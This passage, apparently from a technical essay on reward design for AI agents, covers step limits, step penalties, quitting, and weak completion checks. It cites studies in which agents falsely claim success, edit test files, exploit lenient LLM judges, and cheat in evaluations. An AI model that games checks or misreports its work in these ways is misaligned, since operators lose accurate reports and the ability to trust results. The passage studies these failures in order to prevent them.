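If the limit is part of the task, the right action can depend on how many steps remain. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a car stuck in a queue. If the car stays in the queue, it has a 50% chance of moving forward one place. If it overtakes, it has an 80% chance of moving forward but a 10% chance of crashing, which ends the episode. The only reward is for reaching the exit.

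Suppose the exit is one place away. With one step left, the driver should overtake, which succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 50% for waiting. With two steps left, the driver should wait first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking at once. An agent that can't see the remaining time must treat both situations alike. In the experiment, agents that could see it learned to adjust their risks, while the others learned various worse strategies.

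In another of their examples, which is closer to the problem of quitting, an agent on a small grid has three steps to reach a goal worth 50 or another worth 20, and each move subtracts 1. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to stay put when neither goal was within reach. The one that wasn't kept heading for the nearest goal even when it couldn't get there in time, losing 1 point per move. Its value estimates mixed cases where there was enough time with cases where there wasn't, so it overvalued positions from which it could no longer reach a goal. Training on complete episode rewards would avoid this error, but the agent still couldn't base its choice on the time left.

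Hiding the limit can also make an agent stop too soon. Suppose its draft has a 40% chance of being right. Each further step adds one percentage point but carries a 3% risk of hitting the unseen limit and earning nothing. One more step would lower its chance of success to 0.97 × 0.41, or just under 40%, so it should submit now. If it could see that 30 steps remained, it would keep going and submit at the end with a chance of about 70%.

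An agent can infer the time left from the number of steps it has taken if the limit never changes. A language model that can see its earlier actions could in principle do this, though counting turns is easier than guessing when a 20-minute timeout will end the run.

When the one-legged robot could observe that its episode was about to end, it threw itself forward to gain a little more distance and would then have fallen over. That is the right choice if the task ends there, but not if the limit exists only for training. For the same reason, a coding agent should see its remaining budget only if that budget will also apply after training.

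### Raising the limit during training

Short budgets save computing early in training, when an agent wastes many of its steps, but they may also teach it to prefer quick methods. For example, a quick fix might take 5 steps and succeed 30% of the time, while a careful one takes 15 and succeeds 80% of the time. With a budget of 10 steps, the careful fix always earns 0, so the agent learns the quick one. Raising the budget to 30 helps only if the agent still tries the careful fix often enough for training to reinforce it. Llama did not start abstaining again after binary-reward training, which suggests that an agent may not return to the careful fix by itself.

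Liu and colleagues describe a related risk. A model trained on examples of good stopping may learn to stop whenever a conversation is long, whether or not it has the information it needs. An agent that learned to do this under a short limit would keep doing it in longer tasks.

Golubev and colleagues trained their coding agent in two stages, first with a context limit of 65,000 tokens, then with a limit of 131,000 tokens and twice as many turns. The share of problems the agent solved on the first attempt changed between the stages.

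| Test set | After the shorter stage | After the longer stage |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7% | 39.0% |
| SWE-rebench, May problems | 36.5% | 35.0% |
| SWE-rebench, June problems | 31.2% | 31.7% |

Of the three changes, only the gain on the first test is well outside its margin of error. Even that gain is hard to attribute to longer training episodes, because the second stage also used harder problems and different training settings, and the final agent had the longer context during testing too. Separating these effects would require testing both agents at both limits and training another agent for just as long without raising its limit.

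Giving an agent a larger budget at test time doesn't always help much on its own. When Together AI raised its trained agent's maximum context from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, almost all of the improvement came by 32,000, and raising it further added at most two percentage points.

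## Put a price on steps without rewarding surrender

A step limit cuts the agent off after the same number of steps on every task. If effort lowers the reward instead, the agent has a reason to stop on its own and can stop sooner on tasks that look hopeless. Designers can subtract a fixed amount for every step (a step price), discount later rewards, reward long successful runs less than short ones, or penalize calls to tools such as a search engine.

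All four charges make a quick success worth more than a slow one. They differ in what they do to runs that fail.

| Charge | Success at step n earns | Failing or quitting at step n earns | Quitting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.02 on every step | 1 − 0.02n | −0.02n | when the next step has less than a 2% chance of success |
| Discount of 2% per step | 0.98ⁿ | 0 | never |
| Length penalty on successes only | less for larger n, but above 0 | 0 | never |
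| Price on tool calls | less for more calls | less for more calls, or 0 if only successes pay | only if failed runs pay too |

In the running example, the next step after 60 failures has a 0.07% chance of success. With a 2% discount, success on that step would still earn about 0.29, while quitting earns 0, so the agent should continue. A length penalty on successes gives the same result. Both methods encourage faster success, but neither ever makes quitting better than a small chance of success. With a step price, the agent expects to gain 0.0007 from the next step and lose 0.02, so it should quit. Only a penalty that also applies to failed runs can have this effect.

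The step penalty doesn't have to be exact. If the true loss per step is 0.02 but the designer sets the penalty at 0.01, the agent gives up after 35 failures instead of 27. If the designer sets it at 0.04, the agent gives up after 18. Either mistake lowers the net value per task by less than 0.03. But if the penalty is above 0.08, the agent never starts, because its first step has only an 8% chance of success.

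### How discounting affects an agent with a draft

Discounting puts the most pressure on agents that are nearly finished and hardly any on those making little progress. A 2% discount per step changes the expected reward in the same way as a 2% risk of an unseen cut-off at every step. An agent whose draft has a 90% chance of being right loses 0.018 by waiting one step, while an agent whose draft has a 5% chance loses only 0.001, even though the operator pays the same for both steps.

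If failure earns a negative reward, discounting can encourage delay. Braun's chess program favours quicker wins by multiplying values by 0.99 for each ply (one player's move) in its search. A loss 50 plies away then counts as −0.61 instead of −1, so the losing side gains by dragging the game out. Braun notes this side effect and did not establish that the discount helped. A language model trained with discounted rewards of +1 for a correct submission and −1 for a wrong one has the same incentive to stall if it cannot quit and its chance of being right is below 50%.

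### How a step price works in training

Unlike a binary reward, a per-step penalty lets the agent learn from a group in which every attempt fails. Suppose that on an infeasible task, four attempts quit after 27 steps and earn −0.54 each, while four run to the 100-step limit and earn −2.00 each. The early quits get an advantage of +1 and the long runs −1, so the agent can learn to quit from infeasible tasks, where it most needs to.

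But the size of the penalty doesn't affect these advantages, because the training program divides by the standard deviation. At a penalty of 0.0002 per step, the rewards would be −0.0054 and −0.02, and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Such a small penalty hardly matters in a group with some successes, but in a group with none it pushes the agent towards quitting as hard as a large one would. A designer who picks a tiny penalty to be safe may therefore get less protection than expected on hard tasks the agent can't solve yet.

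### A price that a beginner can't afford

Suppose the agent in the running example is only partly trained, so that each step on a solvable task succeeds with probability h = 0.02 instead of 0.1. Its first step has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, which is less than the step's price of 0.02. Each failure would lower the expected gain further, so the agent should quit at once.

Yet with the full 100 steps, the agent would solve 69% of all tasks. It would use so many steps that it would lose 0.40 per task on average, so quitting is correct for the agent as it is now. But quitting is a poor choice for training, because it prevents practice that might improve the agent, a later benefit that the reward doesn't include. If practice raised h to 0.1, the agent would earn an average of 0.49 per task. Even if training took 10,000 tasks at a loss of 0.40 each, the trained agent would make up the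 loss in about 8,100 tasks.

The agent can't easily recover from this. Once it quits every task immediately, every attempt earns 0 and training no longer changes anything.

A well-known simple example is the continuous version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car receives a large reward at the top but a penalty for the force it uses. An agent that has never reached the top has experienced only the penalty, so it may learn to sit still.

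### Positive rewards, negative rewards and endings

The half-trained agent quits because continuing has a negative value and ending the episode has a value of zero. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied this comparison for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. They define death as the point after which the agent no longer observes or acts, and prove that this is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of zero. If all other rewards are negative, the agent chooses certain death whenever it can, but if they are all zero or higher, it avoids certain death whenever it has something to gain by surviving.

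This is surprising because adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change which behavior is best. But if the agent can end the episode, it can influence the number of steps, T, and adding b to each step's reward changes the total by b × T. If we replaced the per-step penalty in the running example with a bonus of 0.01, an agent that found a solution at step 10 could earn 0.90 more by holding it back until step 100.

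In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found both problems in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish the agent's steps from the expert's, and the agent gets more reward when its steps look like the expert's. One common formula for this reward is always positive. In an example with three situations, the expert goes from the first to the second and then to the goal. An agent that goes back once before finishing gets a reward of about 1.06, compared with 0.77 for copying the expert exactly.

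The bias can also be mistaken for skill. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that gave the same positive reward for every step. A simulated one-legged robot trained this way, without any demonstrations, reached about a third of the expert's score because staying upright keeps the episode going in that task. On tasks where a robot arm had to finish quickly, the always-positive reward failed completely despite 600 demonstrations.

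Another reward formula allows both positive and negative values, but it tends to be negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the agent from the expert. Agents then often learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. This is much like the half-trained agent's problem, except that nobody had deliberately penalized each step.

Their solution was to add a state after the end of the episode and learn a reward for it too, so that ending was no longer worth zero by default. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learned reward of −0.01 per step in that state adds up to −0.99, so small errors in the learned reward can matter. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) raises a more relevant problem: a task may have several endings, only some of which complete it. This applies to an agent that can either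 submit or quit, so the designer has to value those two endings separately.

### Ways to protect a half-trained agent

The simplest remedy is to reward only success at first and add the step penalty later. In the running example, with the penalty in place, the first step is worth taking only if h exceeds 0.025. Even at h = 0.03, the agent would give up after 23 failures and solve only 40% of tasks, so it makes sense to wait until h is well above 0.025 before adding the penalty.

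A step penalty can also be introduced too late. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama with a binary reward, it never went back to abstaining, so a designer who delays the penalty has to make sure the agent still quits occasionally when the penalty begins.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, 2026) separates training for accuracy from training for efficiency. The agent first learned to solve tasks and then to rely less on tools. Yan reports far fewer tool calls and higher accuracy, which suggests that a designer may not need to choose by hand when training shifts from accuracy to efficiency. However, fewer calls do not imply better decisions about quitting.

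A second remedy is to multiply the step penalty by the agent's measured success rate on each task. With 100 steps, the half-trained agent succeeds in 87% of attempts at solvable tasks, so a full penalty of 0.02 shrinks to about 0.017. Each step on such a task gains 0.02, which is more than the reduced penalty, so persisting is now worthwhile. Infeasible tasks have a success rate of zero, so they carry no penalty.

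But this also removes the reason to quit. A step has no price if the task is infeasible and is worth more than its price if the task is solvable, so the agent should continue to the limit however unlikely success has become. Scaling the price to the success rate across the whole training set would avoid this. At an overall success rate of 69%, the price would be 0.014 on every task, which is low enough for the half-trained agent to start, and it would still apply to infeasible tasks. If the agent began to quit too often, the success rate would fall and lower the price again.

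Potential-based shaping is an older idea, from Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 paper *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a number for how promising each situation looks, and adds a reward for every change in it:

added reward = γ × Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

For a coding agent, Φ might be the share of tests that pass. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving

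total added = γᵀ × Φ(final situation) − Φ(first situation)

If Φ is zero at every ending, the hints' total depends only on where the agent started. The agent can't influence that, so the hints don't change which policy is best.

The condition on endings is essential for an agent that can quit. Suppose the agent starts with no tests passing, gets six out of ten to pass, and quits. If the designer leaves Φ at 0.6 and γ is 1, the agent keeps an extra reward of 0.6 for unfinished work. Setting Φ to zero at the ending subtracts that 0.6, whether the agent quits or submits.

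Shaping adds the same total whatever the agent does, so the half-trained agent still earns more on average by quitting than by persisting. Shaping may help when a critic evaluates individual steps, because the agent can then learn which steps make progress before it has completed many tasks. But it has no effect in group-relative training that scores only whole episodes. All attempts at a task start from the same situation, so they get the same addition, which disappears when the program subtracts the group's mean score.

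### What happened when researchers priced tool calls

Recent experiments with language models mostly penalize tool calls. Each call's result also stays in the model's context, so the model has to process it again at every later step.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, scaled the reward for a correct answer by how few calls the model had made. Their method is called OTC. In one version, the scaling factor for m calls is

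cos(mπ / (2m + c))

where c controls how quickly the reward falls. With c = 4, for example, a correct answer earns 1 without any calls, 0.50 after four and 0.26 after ten. The method cut calls by up to 68.3% while keeping accuracy comparable.

Only successes earn this reward, so quitting can't earn more than trying. But guessing from memory can earn more than looking something up. With c = 4, a guess that is right 30% of the time earns 0.30 on average, while an answer that is right 50% of the time after four searches earns 0.25. An agent that guesses still gives an answer, so counting how often it quits would not reveal the problem.

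Wang and colleagues also measure tool productivity, the number of correct answers divided by the number of calls. A model that answers 30 of 100 questions correctly with one call in total scores higher than one that answers 60 correctly with 60 calls. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the incentive to a problem's difficulty, reports more than 3.6 times OTC's productivity on the 2024 AIME. That comparison allowed at most one call per problem, so it is weak evidence about when to stop in a long task.

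In *HiPRAG*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish useful searches from wasteful ones. During training, they had the agent answer each of its search queries again without search results. If another language model judged the answer equivalent to the one the agent had reached by searching, they counted the search as unnecessary. They also checked the steps where the agent relied on memory, and counted each error as a missed search. A correct, properly formatted answer earned a bonus proportional to the share of steps with neither fault.

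The share of unnecessary searches fell to 2.3%, from more than 27% in earlier systems, and average accuracy reached 67.2% for the larger of two models. But even in the best case, 29.0% of the steps without a search contained an error. The remaining problem was mostly too little searching. The bonus also depends on a proportion, so an agent could dilute one wasteful search by adding easy steps. With one bad step, going from four steps to eight raises the score from 75% to 87.5%.

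Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed comparison in *CARE-PO*. They trained models of three sizes on 300 research questions and tested them on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and code. Each run could make up to 20 calls. Their reward compares the number of calls with a reference budget for the question. Before training, a language model estimated each budget by reducing a known successful run to its essential steps. An extra call therefore matters less on a question that needs ten calls than on one that needs three.

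A correct answer earns between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on efficiency. A failed run earns partial credit for the evidence it found, and this credit also shrinks with extra calls. At the more generous of two effort settings, a failed run that found all the evidence earns between 0.15 and 0.45, while one that made no calls earns 0. This gives a failing agent a reason to stop once it has found what it can, but not to give up at the start.

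| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.3 calls | 28.1%, 4.1 calls | 31.9%, 5.0 calls | 31.9%, 7.6 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.3 calls | 40.6%, 5.0 calls | 39.8%, 3.4 calls | 43.8%, 4.4 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.7 calls | 52.1%, 5.6 calls | 57.4%, 5.2 calls | 54.7%, 6.1 calls |

The table shows the share of GAIA questions answered correctly and the average number of tool calls. The OTC result for the largest model comes from a copy saved partway through training. After step 300, that model's calls fell to 0.01 per attempt. In a longer run it again stopped calling tools, and its success rate on the training questions also fell. The two smaller models trained with OTC did not collapse.

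Ye and colleagues guarded against a collapse partly by adding a known successful run to each group of eight attempts. If all eight fail without making any calls and the added run earns 0.6, each failure gets an advantage of −0.35 instead of zero. This gives the agent a way out of the state where the half-trained agent got stuck, but only on tasks that somebody has already solved. CARE-PO's models kept using tools at all three sizes, but Ye and colleagues did not test the method without the added run, so we can't tell how much that run contributed.

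More than half of the reduction in calls came from having fewer runs that went on too long. The untrained 9-billion-parameter model used all 20 calls in 15.6% of its runs, and almost all of those ended in wrong answers. At the low-effort setting, the share fell to 1.4%. But another language model classified 21% of the removed calls as necessary.

The loss was greater on questions that needed only a few searches. On 2Wiki, one set of such questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort. OTC similarly hurt the smallest model on another set, HotpotQA, where calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8 per question and the success rate fell from 45.2% to 30.6%.

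Prompting a model to make fewer calls isn't a good substitute for training it to. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model made slightly more calls and its success rate fell to 35.4%. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that when prompts discouraged calls, one small model lost about 2.5 times as much accuracy per saved call on hard tasks as on easy ones.

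None of this shows that penalising calls can teach a model to recognise a hopeless task. Every question in CARE-PO's training set came with a successful run, so none was infeasible, and when the model didn't make another call, it usually gave an answer. It could have learned to stop repeating useless searches without learning when to give up.

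## Make the completion check strong enough

A penalty on each step gives an agent a reason to stop, but its reward for stopping depends on the completion check, which is the test, program or judge that decides whether a finished episode counts as success. So far, the agent in the running example has submitted only when it had a solution. If the check sometimes passes unfinished work, the agent can also claim success without a solution and may still be rewarded. This is called a premature success declaration.

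### How false passes move the stopping point

Suppose the check passes unfinished work with probability s. A pass earns 1, so an agent that stops without a solution and claims success earns s on average. One more step has a belief × h chance of raising that s to 1, so the agent should stop once

belief × h × (1 − s) < c

The same formula holds for any expected sum s that the designer pays for stopping unsolved, including a reward for openly quitting.

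With s = 0.3, the agent stops when its belief falls below 28.6% instead of 20%, which happens after 22 failures instead of 27. At s = 0.75, the first step has an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.02, which equals the step penalty, so the agent does no better by starting than by not starting. Above s = 0.75, the best plan is to claim success without doing any work.

| Chance that unfinished work passes | Agent stops after | Tasks it solves | Tasks the check counts as solved |
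|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 failures | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| 0.3 | 22 failures | 72.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.5 | 18 failures | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| 0.7 | 7 failures | 41.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.8 | 0 failures | 0% | 80.0% |

The last column barely changes while the real success rate falls to zero, so a designer who watched only the recorded rate would think the weaker checks produced better agents.

At s = 0.3, the five missing steps matter very little, since net value per task stays at about 0.49. The harm comes from false claims. Quitting earns nothing and a false claim earns 0.3, so the agent never quits, and 28% of tasks end in a false claim. The check catches most of these, but about 8% of all tasks are still reported to the operator as finished when they aren't.

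### Why free steps don't prevent early claims

When steps are free, a fully rational agent would still work until its budget ran out and only then claim success.

A learning agent may not get that far, because it can come across false passes sooner than real solutions. On the earlier hard task, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of including a real solution. If the agent makes a false claim in one attempt in eight, and the check passes 30% of those claims, the group has a 26% chance of including a false pass. A false pass that is the only pass in its group gets the full advantage of +2.65.

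The half-trained agent from the previous section (h = 0.02) has the same problem. With a budget of 20 free steps, working and submitting only real solutions earns 0.27 on average, while claiming success immediately earns 0.30. Working for 20 steps and then claiming success whether or not it has solved the task would earn 0.49, but the agent has to try that combination before training can reinforce it. Every early claim also gives it less practice at solving the task.

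*CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that fits this account. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that combined tests and a judge, and the rate of fabricated completion rose from 31% to 78% within 10 training steps. The paper does not report how often the model found real solutions, so the pilot shows that false claims can become more common quickly, but not why they did.

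Some false passes are also easier to learn than others. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines errors in a check that the same kind of response can exploit across many tasks. At every learning rate that let training converge, the model exploited an error more when it applied more widely. The effect disappeared when each task had its own copy of the model. Two repairs that removed the same number of errors from a check led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. A model can confidently say the work is done on nearly every task, so a check that rewards this is probably worse than its average error rate suggests.

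### Checks that rely on what the agent writes

The weakest possible check is the agent's own report. If the designer pays for the words "task complete", s is 1.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines agents that handle email, payments and shopping in AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps. Each agent could record its own status as success or failure. Two of the four agent designs recorded success whenever they finished, whether or not the task had succeeded. The other two sometimes recorded failure, but 75.8% of their failed runs with a recorded status were marked as successes. The underlying models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are now old.

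Designers more often use a language model as the judge. It reads a record of the run and decides whether the agent succeeded, so it can be used on tasks that no simple rule can check. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with expert verdicts on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents. No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs each one passed had failed.

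The share of failed runs that pass, s, can be very different from that 30%. One of the better judges, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and passed 83.1% of the successful runs. If 30% of all runs had succeeded, that judge would have passed about 15% of the failures.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured s directly. They had people label 1,019 runs by agents operating computers and phones, then tested 27 judges on those runs. They also picked out 284 hard runs, most of which trained annotators had disagreed on.

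| Judge | Failed runs it passed | The same, hard runs | Successful runs it rejected | The same, hard runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.1% | 30.3% | 8.9% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.2% | 32.3% | 8.2% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18.2% | 50.0% | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.0% | 82.8% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 53.7% | 98.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

On hard runs, the last two judges accept false claims far more often than it takes to make an immediate false claim the best plan in the running example. The hard runs are deliberately unrepresentative, but they may be the better guide to training, because training pushes an agent towards whatever its judge gets wrong.

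When these judges err, they are usually too lenient, because they rely on the agent's own account. When Sun and colleagues changed which screenshots a judge saw, its accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and reversed 22.7% of verdicts. Advani found the same weakness in customer-service tasks, where judges rated runs with confident closing language as more complete regardless of the real outcome.

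None of the five judges in that study could reliably separate false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. Telling the two apart is harder than judging an ordinary mix of runs, since real successes also tend to end confidently.

### Checks that examine the work

Being persuasive doesn't help an agent pass tests, but it can cheat in other ways. If the agent can see the tests, it can write code that passes them without doing the task. If it can edit them, it may not need to write the code. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports how often such problems occurred during the development of a training system for coding agents. Before the developers added defences, agents edited test files in 2.4–19.4% of cases and consulted the project's history, which could reveal the fix, in 4.6–20.5%. In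 another 2.5%, the grading program installed the correct fix itself, so the reward didn't depend on the agent's work.

Keeping the tests hidden until grading removes the simplest shortcuts, though a persistent agent may still extract information about them. Hidden tests still cover only what their author thought to test. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But it had put the changes in the wrong place, so the person who asked for them didn't get them.

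A state check inspects what the agent left behind, such as a database record or the contents of a spreadsheet. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared this method with a language-model judge on 120 runs that people had also graded, and the state check agreed with the human grades more often. One reason is that important mistakes can be almost invisible on a screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells, an error that a program reading the file can easily detect.

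But a correct final state doesn't show that the agent reached it properly. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-scored customer-service runs, counting a run as a success only if the agent had also followed the required procedure. GPT-5's success rate on retail tasks fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%.

### What happens when training uses a weak check

In several experiments, the reward kept rising after real performance had stopped improving. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes the most extreme case. A vision-language model judged the progress of a simulated robot that had to fit a nut, and it often reported success before the robot had finished. Training raised the reward from the model, but the robot never completed the task.

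*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, on medical and science questions. The weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76–82% of the time, and the strong judge 92%. In training with the weak judge, the reward rose sharply, but the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint. Throughout training, the panel still rejected some of what the strong judge newly credited.

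An agent can raise its score without improving its work even when no model parameters are trained. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improvement loop in which a defect-finding agent raised its judged score by changing its phrasing, while its actual precision didn't change.

None of these experiments isolates the decision to stop, but they show that an agent can learn to exploit the completion check instead of improving at the task. When the check can be exploited this way, training rewards stopping early.

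### How often recent models declare success falsely

The most direct evidence on current models comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within the models' context limits, then checked each run's record to see which files the agent had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

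Even by that generous standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, they claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% they didn't mention the gap. The combined share of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the planted defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

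Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so we can infer little from these rates about ordinary use. The rates also don't show that rewards caused the behaviour. A model might claim a full review because training rewarded reports that looked complete, or because in training it had always finished the reviews it claimed to have finished.

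The rate of false success claims also varies with the task and with whether someone else can check the result. In Advani's customer-service data, false claims made up nearly half of failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked. Telecom is only one set of tasks, with 15 false claims, so other differences could explain its lower rate. On failed robot-control attempts in *CodeActionBench* (2026), Astra falsely claimed success 15.0% of the time, and Opus 34.2% or 26.8%, depending on the software around it. Opus also ran out of budget more often without making any claim, so its rate of false belief could be higher than its rate of false claims.

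Developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the reports they publish about new models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic reports measurements of false completion claims in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents (copies it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

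Weak checks can distort evaluations as well as training. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used forbidden methods more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

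| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same attempts. METR doesn't consider any of the three robust. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data on several of the longest tasks, much as filtering out truncated runs can leave an unrepresentative sample. Such cheating differs from stopping early, and some of it may take considerable work. But a training program that had accepted those attempts would have reinforced them as real solutions.

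### What a strict check costs

A stricter check can reduce false passes, but it will also reject more correct work. The rule-based checks that Lù and colleagues examined rejected 44.1% of the runs that experts considered successful. When the right answer was "Acadia National Park", for example, the rule rejected a full sentence naming the park because it required an exact match.

Suppose the check rejects correct work with probability f and the agent can submit only once. A solution is then worth 1 − f, and the agent should stop once

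belief × h × (1 − f − s) < c

With f = 0.44 and no false passes, the agent in the running example gives up after 19 failures instead of 27, so both kinds of error make it stop sooner.

If the agent can see the rejection and try again, the effect reverses, because the agent treats its correct solution as another failure and keeps working. When steps carry no penalty and the agent can take up to 100 steps, a solvable task takes about 10. A check that will never accept the agent's solution therefore adds about 90 wasted steps, during which the agent may break that solution. A check that rejects every correct solution makes the task effectively infeasible.

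Agents can also work past success for reasons other than a strict check. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested models that control a simulated body. In 201 of the 399 episodes where one model reached its goal, it never reported success and mostly kept moving around.

Some evidence suggests that false rejects harm learning less than false passes. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) compared the two errors in agents that followed instructions in simple simulated worlds, and found that removing some deserved rewards did less damage than adding small undeserved ones. Designers may not have to choose between the two errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses a rule that needs little compute as the main check for maths answers, and has a small language model recheck only answers the rule rejects. This limits the extra checking, but each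 recheck could pass a wrong answer.

### Comparing the remedies

Better judges are the easiest remedy to price. Sun and colleagues put the cost of judging their 1,019 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 at about $100, or 10 cents per run. They consider this too expensive for training that needs millions of verdicts, at roughly $100,000 per million. Smaller projects could afford it. At the same price, judging the roughly 7,200 attempts in Chen and colleagues' main experiment would cost about $700.

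| Remedy | What it requires | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|
| Strong general judge | about 10 cents per run | passes 11% of failed runs, 30% of hard ones |
| Judge trained for the purpose (OS-Shepherd-35B) | 30–60 times less than frontier judges, after training | passes 14% of failed runs, 40% of hard ones |
| Majority vote of three judges | several times the cost of one | about one percentage point more accurate |
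| Hidden tests | tests for every task, kept out of the agent's reach | block direct editing; gaps in coverage remain |
| State check | a program for every task | agrees with people more often than a judge does |

Voting helps so little because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Requiring all of them to agree should reduce false passes further but increase false rejects. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes ZeroGUI, a system that uses unanimous votes to reduce false passes.

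A strict judge can also be quite accurate. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a judge based on GPT-5.6-Terra passed none of the 60 tasks that people had marked as failed, but it rejected 5 of the 20 they had passed. With only 60 failures, the judge's actual false-pass rate could plausibly be up to about 5%, and nobody had trained an agent against it.

Developers can also keep the imperfect check and audit a sample of its verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses correct labels for some of the responses to adjust the training updates. This reversed the trend in a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness fell. The approach may be worthwhile when a person can reliably judge any single run but can't judge all of them.

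Penalizing false claims doesn't require a new check. If the agent loses d whenever the check catches a false claim, such a claim earns s − (1 − s) × d on average. Quitting, which earns zero, is better once d exceeds s / (1 − s), which is 0.43 for s = 0.3 and 3 for s = 0.75. The agent then quits after 27 failures, as it would with a perfect check. If the agent can't quit, it has to keep going to avoid the penalty. With s = 0.3 and d = 1, it would still make the false claim after 31 failures.

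The penalty also applies to correct work that the check rejects. With f = 0.44 and d = 1, a real solution receives an average reward of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. The first step then adds less than 0.01 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.02, so the agent should quit every task immediately. Designers should therefore measure the false-reject rate before penalizing false claims.

Rewarding a truthful status report separately avoids this. Suppose the agent must state whether it finished, and the check grades the work regardless of that statement. If the statement matches the verdict, the agent gets an extra reward t. On unsolved work, admitting failure is then better than claiming success as long as s is below one half. The bonus doesn't encourage stopping, because the agent can also get it by finishing. The gain from a solution is 1 − s × (1 − t), slightly more than the 1 − s without the bonus.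 With s = 0.3 and t = 0.2, the agent stops after 23 failures instead of 22, and reports those failures honestly.

OpenAI has tried something similar. According to Smyth and colleagues, the company blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, so it trained models on infeasible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. This doesn't show that the remedy failed, because there is no version of GPT-5.6 trained without it for comparison. Also, a model that learns to admit that a task is impossible may not learn to admit that it skipped part of a possible one.

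## Decide how many impossible tasks to include

OpenAI's effort to train models to report failure honestly relied on tasks that nobody could complete. A designer can add such tasks deliberately, but a large training set probably contains some already, because of faulty instructions or tests. It also contains tasks that the agent can't do yet but might learn to do. All three kinds can produce the same run of zero rewards, although the agent should learn something different from each.

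### What a hopeless task teaches

| Task | What the agent should learn | What a binary reward teaches |
|---|---|---|
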